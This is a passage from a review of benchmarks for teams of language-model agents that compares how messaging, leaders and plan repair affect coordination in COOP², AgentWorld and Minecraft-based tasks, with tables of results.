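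GPT-5.4, the only strong model in *COOP²*, may be a special case. On Hard in ALEM, it earned 11.8% of the ordinary points, second only to Gemini, but only 4.2% of the coordination points, less than half the share earned by the far smaller Gemma 4 26B. An agent that works well alone but coordinates badly has less to gain from a conversation. Tessera and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 without messages, so nobody knows whether free messages would help it. In their experiments, all six teams that mixed models earned a smaller share of the coordination points than their members averaged in teams of identical models, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points.

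*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in a turn-based role-playing game, where sending a message uses up the agent's turn. In one task, miners dig ore and coal, a smelter makes iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Teams of Gemini 3 Flash agents completed 52% of all the tasks and 54% of a subset of 35. Teams that couldn't send messages completed 23%, and one agent with every role and item completed 29%, apparently on the same subset. Giving the silent teams a plan written by people didn't help, and they completed 18%. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents who can't talk also can't repair a plan when something goes wrong.

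In *AgentWorld*, models that sent more messages did not necessarily complete more tasks. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and completed 36% of the tasks, while Gemini sent 11. DeepSeek R1 70B sent the fewest, about eight, and completed 20%. Shu and colleagues found that the largest group of Gemini's communication errors, 38%, was outdated or repeated messages, such as asking for sticks after a teammate had already made the staff that needed them.

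Messages clearly helped in these experiments when they took one turn or none. In *COOP²*, a leader's message stopped the whole team until everyone had answered, and a model that could earn hundreds of points by carrying on alone lost more from the delay than it gained. The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that talking hurts strong models.

### Which constraints the teams failed to meet

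*COOP²* also records why attempts to collect something failed. For each attempt e and each constraint c, the shortfall is

v = 1 − min(s, 1)

where s measures how far the team met the constraint. A shortfall of 0 means that it met the constraint in full, and 1 means that it didn't meet it at all. The table shows the average shortfall for dependency (missing tools) and for place (too few agents close enough).

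| Team | Dependency: no talking | Dependency: leader | Dependency: in turn | Place: no talking | Place: leader | Place: in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Three GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Three Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Six GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
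| Six GPT-5.4-mini | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Six Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The researchers link dependency failures to weaker models, but that holds mainly for teams that talk. Without talking, all three models had nearly the same dependency shortfall in teams of three. When agents talked, GPT-5.4's shortfall fell, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose in teams of three. The rise fits the account of a weak leader giving out impossible tasks. A low shortfall can also mean that a team attempted very little. Llama 4 Scout had almost no dependency failures when its agents spoke in turn, probably because it collected wood, which requires no tool.

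The same caution applies to place, where GPT-5.4 had the highest shortfall. The smaller models mostly went for resources that one agent can collect, so an agent next to a tree already met the requirement. GPT-5.4 more often went for resources that need two or three agents nearby, and its teammates often weren't there. Its shortfall partly reflects this choice of harder targets, but it also shows that a stronger model doesn't solve the problem of getting agents to the same spot. Talking reduced the shortfall only slightly in most cases.

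In this game, agents that gathered around a resource seldom failed to act together. The shortfall from poor timing was at most 0.06.

### Repairing a plan before it fails

The researchers' repair method uses the same four constraints to catch likely failures early. Each agent's plan includes a target resource, and the program groups agents with the same target. Before the game moves on, simple hand-written rules estimate how likely each group is to meet each constraint. If an estimate falls below a threshold, the program opens a temporary conversation for that group and tells the agents which constraint they are likely to fail. The agents revise their plans and can call in others. The program then opens no new conversation about that target for a while, so that the team doesn't discuss it endlessly.

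For example, two agents might plan to mine an iron ore that takes three agents to mine. The program would start a conversation between them about being one agent short, and they could ask a third to join or choose another target.

*COOP²* reports that its method improves task success in both games and with all three ways of talking, but the results it prints come from a single run with three GPT-5.4-mini agents and a leader, which isn't enough to establish this. In that run, the first repair moved the team from collecting wood to making tools. The agents then collected stone and later coal, and the score rose sharply near the end. Scores for this kind of team vary by more than half their average between runs, so this run could have gone well by luck. A proper test would compare play with and without repair in the same settings and under the same time limit, because repair conversations also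 take time.

The program checks the agents' plans against the game's rules, much as AutoMem's final harness blocked actions when the agent lacked the required materials. Part of any improvement would therefore come from the rules built into the program.

### Language-model teams in Minecraft

*MineCollab* tests teams of two to five agents on cooking, crafting and building. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, gave the agents 47 ready-made commands, such as handing four logs to a named player, so that clumsy movement wouldn't hide poor cooperation. The tasks divide what the team needs among its members. To craft a bookshelf, for example, one agent may hold the books and another the planks, and some agents can't see the recipe. In one version of the cooking task, an agent must bake a cake, but only its teammate has the recipe. The agents talk in pairs,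 and each can ignore a message or carry on with its work.

| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 36% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on successful games | 28% | 18% | 20% |

Crafting and cooking are scored by success rate, and building by how closely the result matches a blueprint. Success at crafting and cooking fell from as much as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five. White and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of keeping track of who has what, and found agents cooking the same dish or getting in each other's way. Larger teams may also have had more dishes to finish, and one missing dish fails the whole task. Performance dropped by more than 15% when agents had to explain a multi-step plan to a teammate instead of each having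 it from the start. In the building tasks, an agent sometimes tore down a layer of stone that a teammate had just placed.

The trained 8B model learned from successful games played by Llama 3.3 70B and outperformed the larger model at crafting. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) instead trains language models together by reinforcement learning, on tasks that include building a bridge in Minecraft.

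Unlike *MineCollab*, where agents can take their time, *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of two to eight agents on tasks where delay is dangerous. A language model drafted 750 tasks, and a program removed the impossible ones, leaving 634. In some, the team has to build a shelter before lava, water or snow arrives. In others, it mines blocks that vanish after a while, or fights a boss that keeps summoning help. The agents differ in their tools, speed and range of sight. They start with the tools they need, so the tasks test division of labour rather than progress through the technology tree.

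To check whether a task really needs a team, the researchers calculate

𝒩 = minₐ ( Σₖ workloadₖ / throughputₐ,ₖ ) / T_max

The sum is the time agent a would need to do all the work alone, T_max is the time available, and the formula uses the fastest agent. A value above 1 means that no agent could finish alone, even if walking and thinking took no time. The average is between 1.1 and 1.4 for the three kinds of task. It is about 1.8 for *MineCollab*'s cooking and crafting tasks, but a slow decision carries no comparable danger in those tasks.

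Every task ran both with the game paused while the models thought and in real time. The agents either send their observations to a leader, which assigns the work, or negotiate as equals. The last column shows results for a program that uses no language model and has complete information about the task. The other results are for GPT-5.1.

| Task | Leader, paused | Leader, real time | Equals, paused | Equals, real time | Program with full knowledge |
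|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% | 91% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% | 80% |
| Fight a boss | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% | 59% |

Each call to the model took about 20 seconds, and the teams had on average only 25 to 44 seconds before something went irreversibly wrong. In real time, a team could therefore make one or two decisions before that point. DeepSeek-R1 did no better and scored at most 2% in real time.

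With the game paused, teams with a leader did better than teams that negotiated in two of the three tasks. Messages and model calls multiplied as negotiating teams grew, and the paused games still had a 40-minute limit, which large teams often approached. Thinking time wasn't the only obstacle, because the program with full knowledge did much better than either arrangement. It knew where the danger would come from or when new blocks and enemies appeared, while the agents had to piece this together from what each of them could see. Yi and colleagues didn't test a team that doesn't talk, so their results show which kind of conversation needs fewer messages and model calls, but not whether these teams would have done better in silence.
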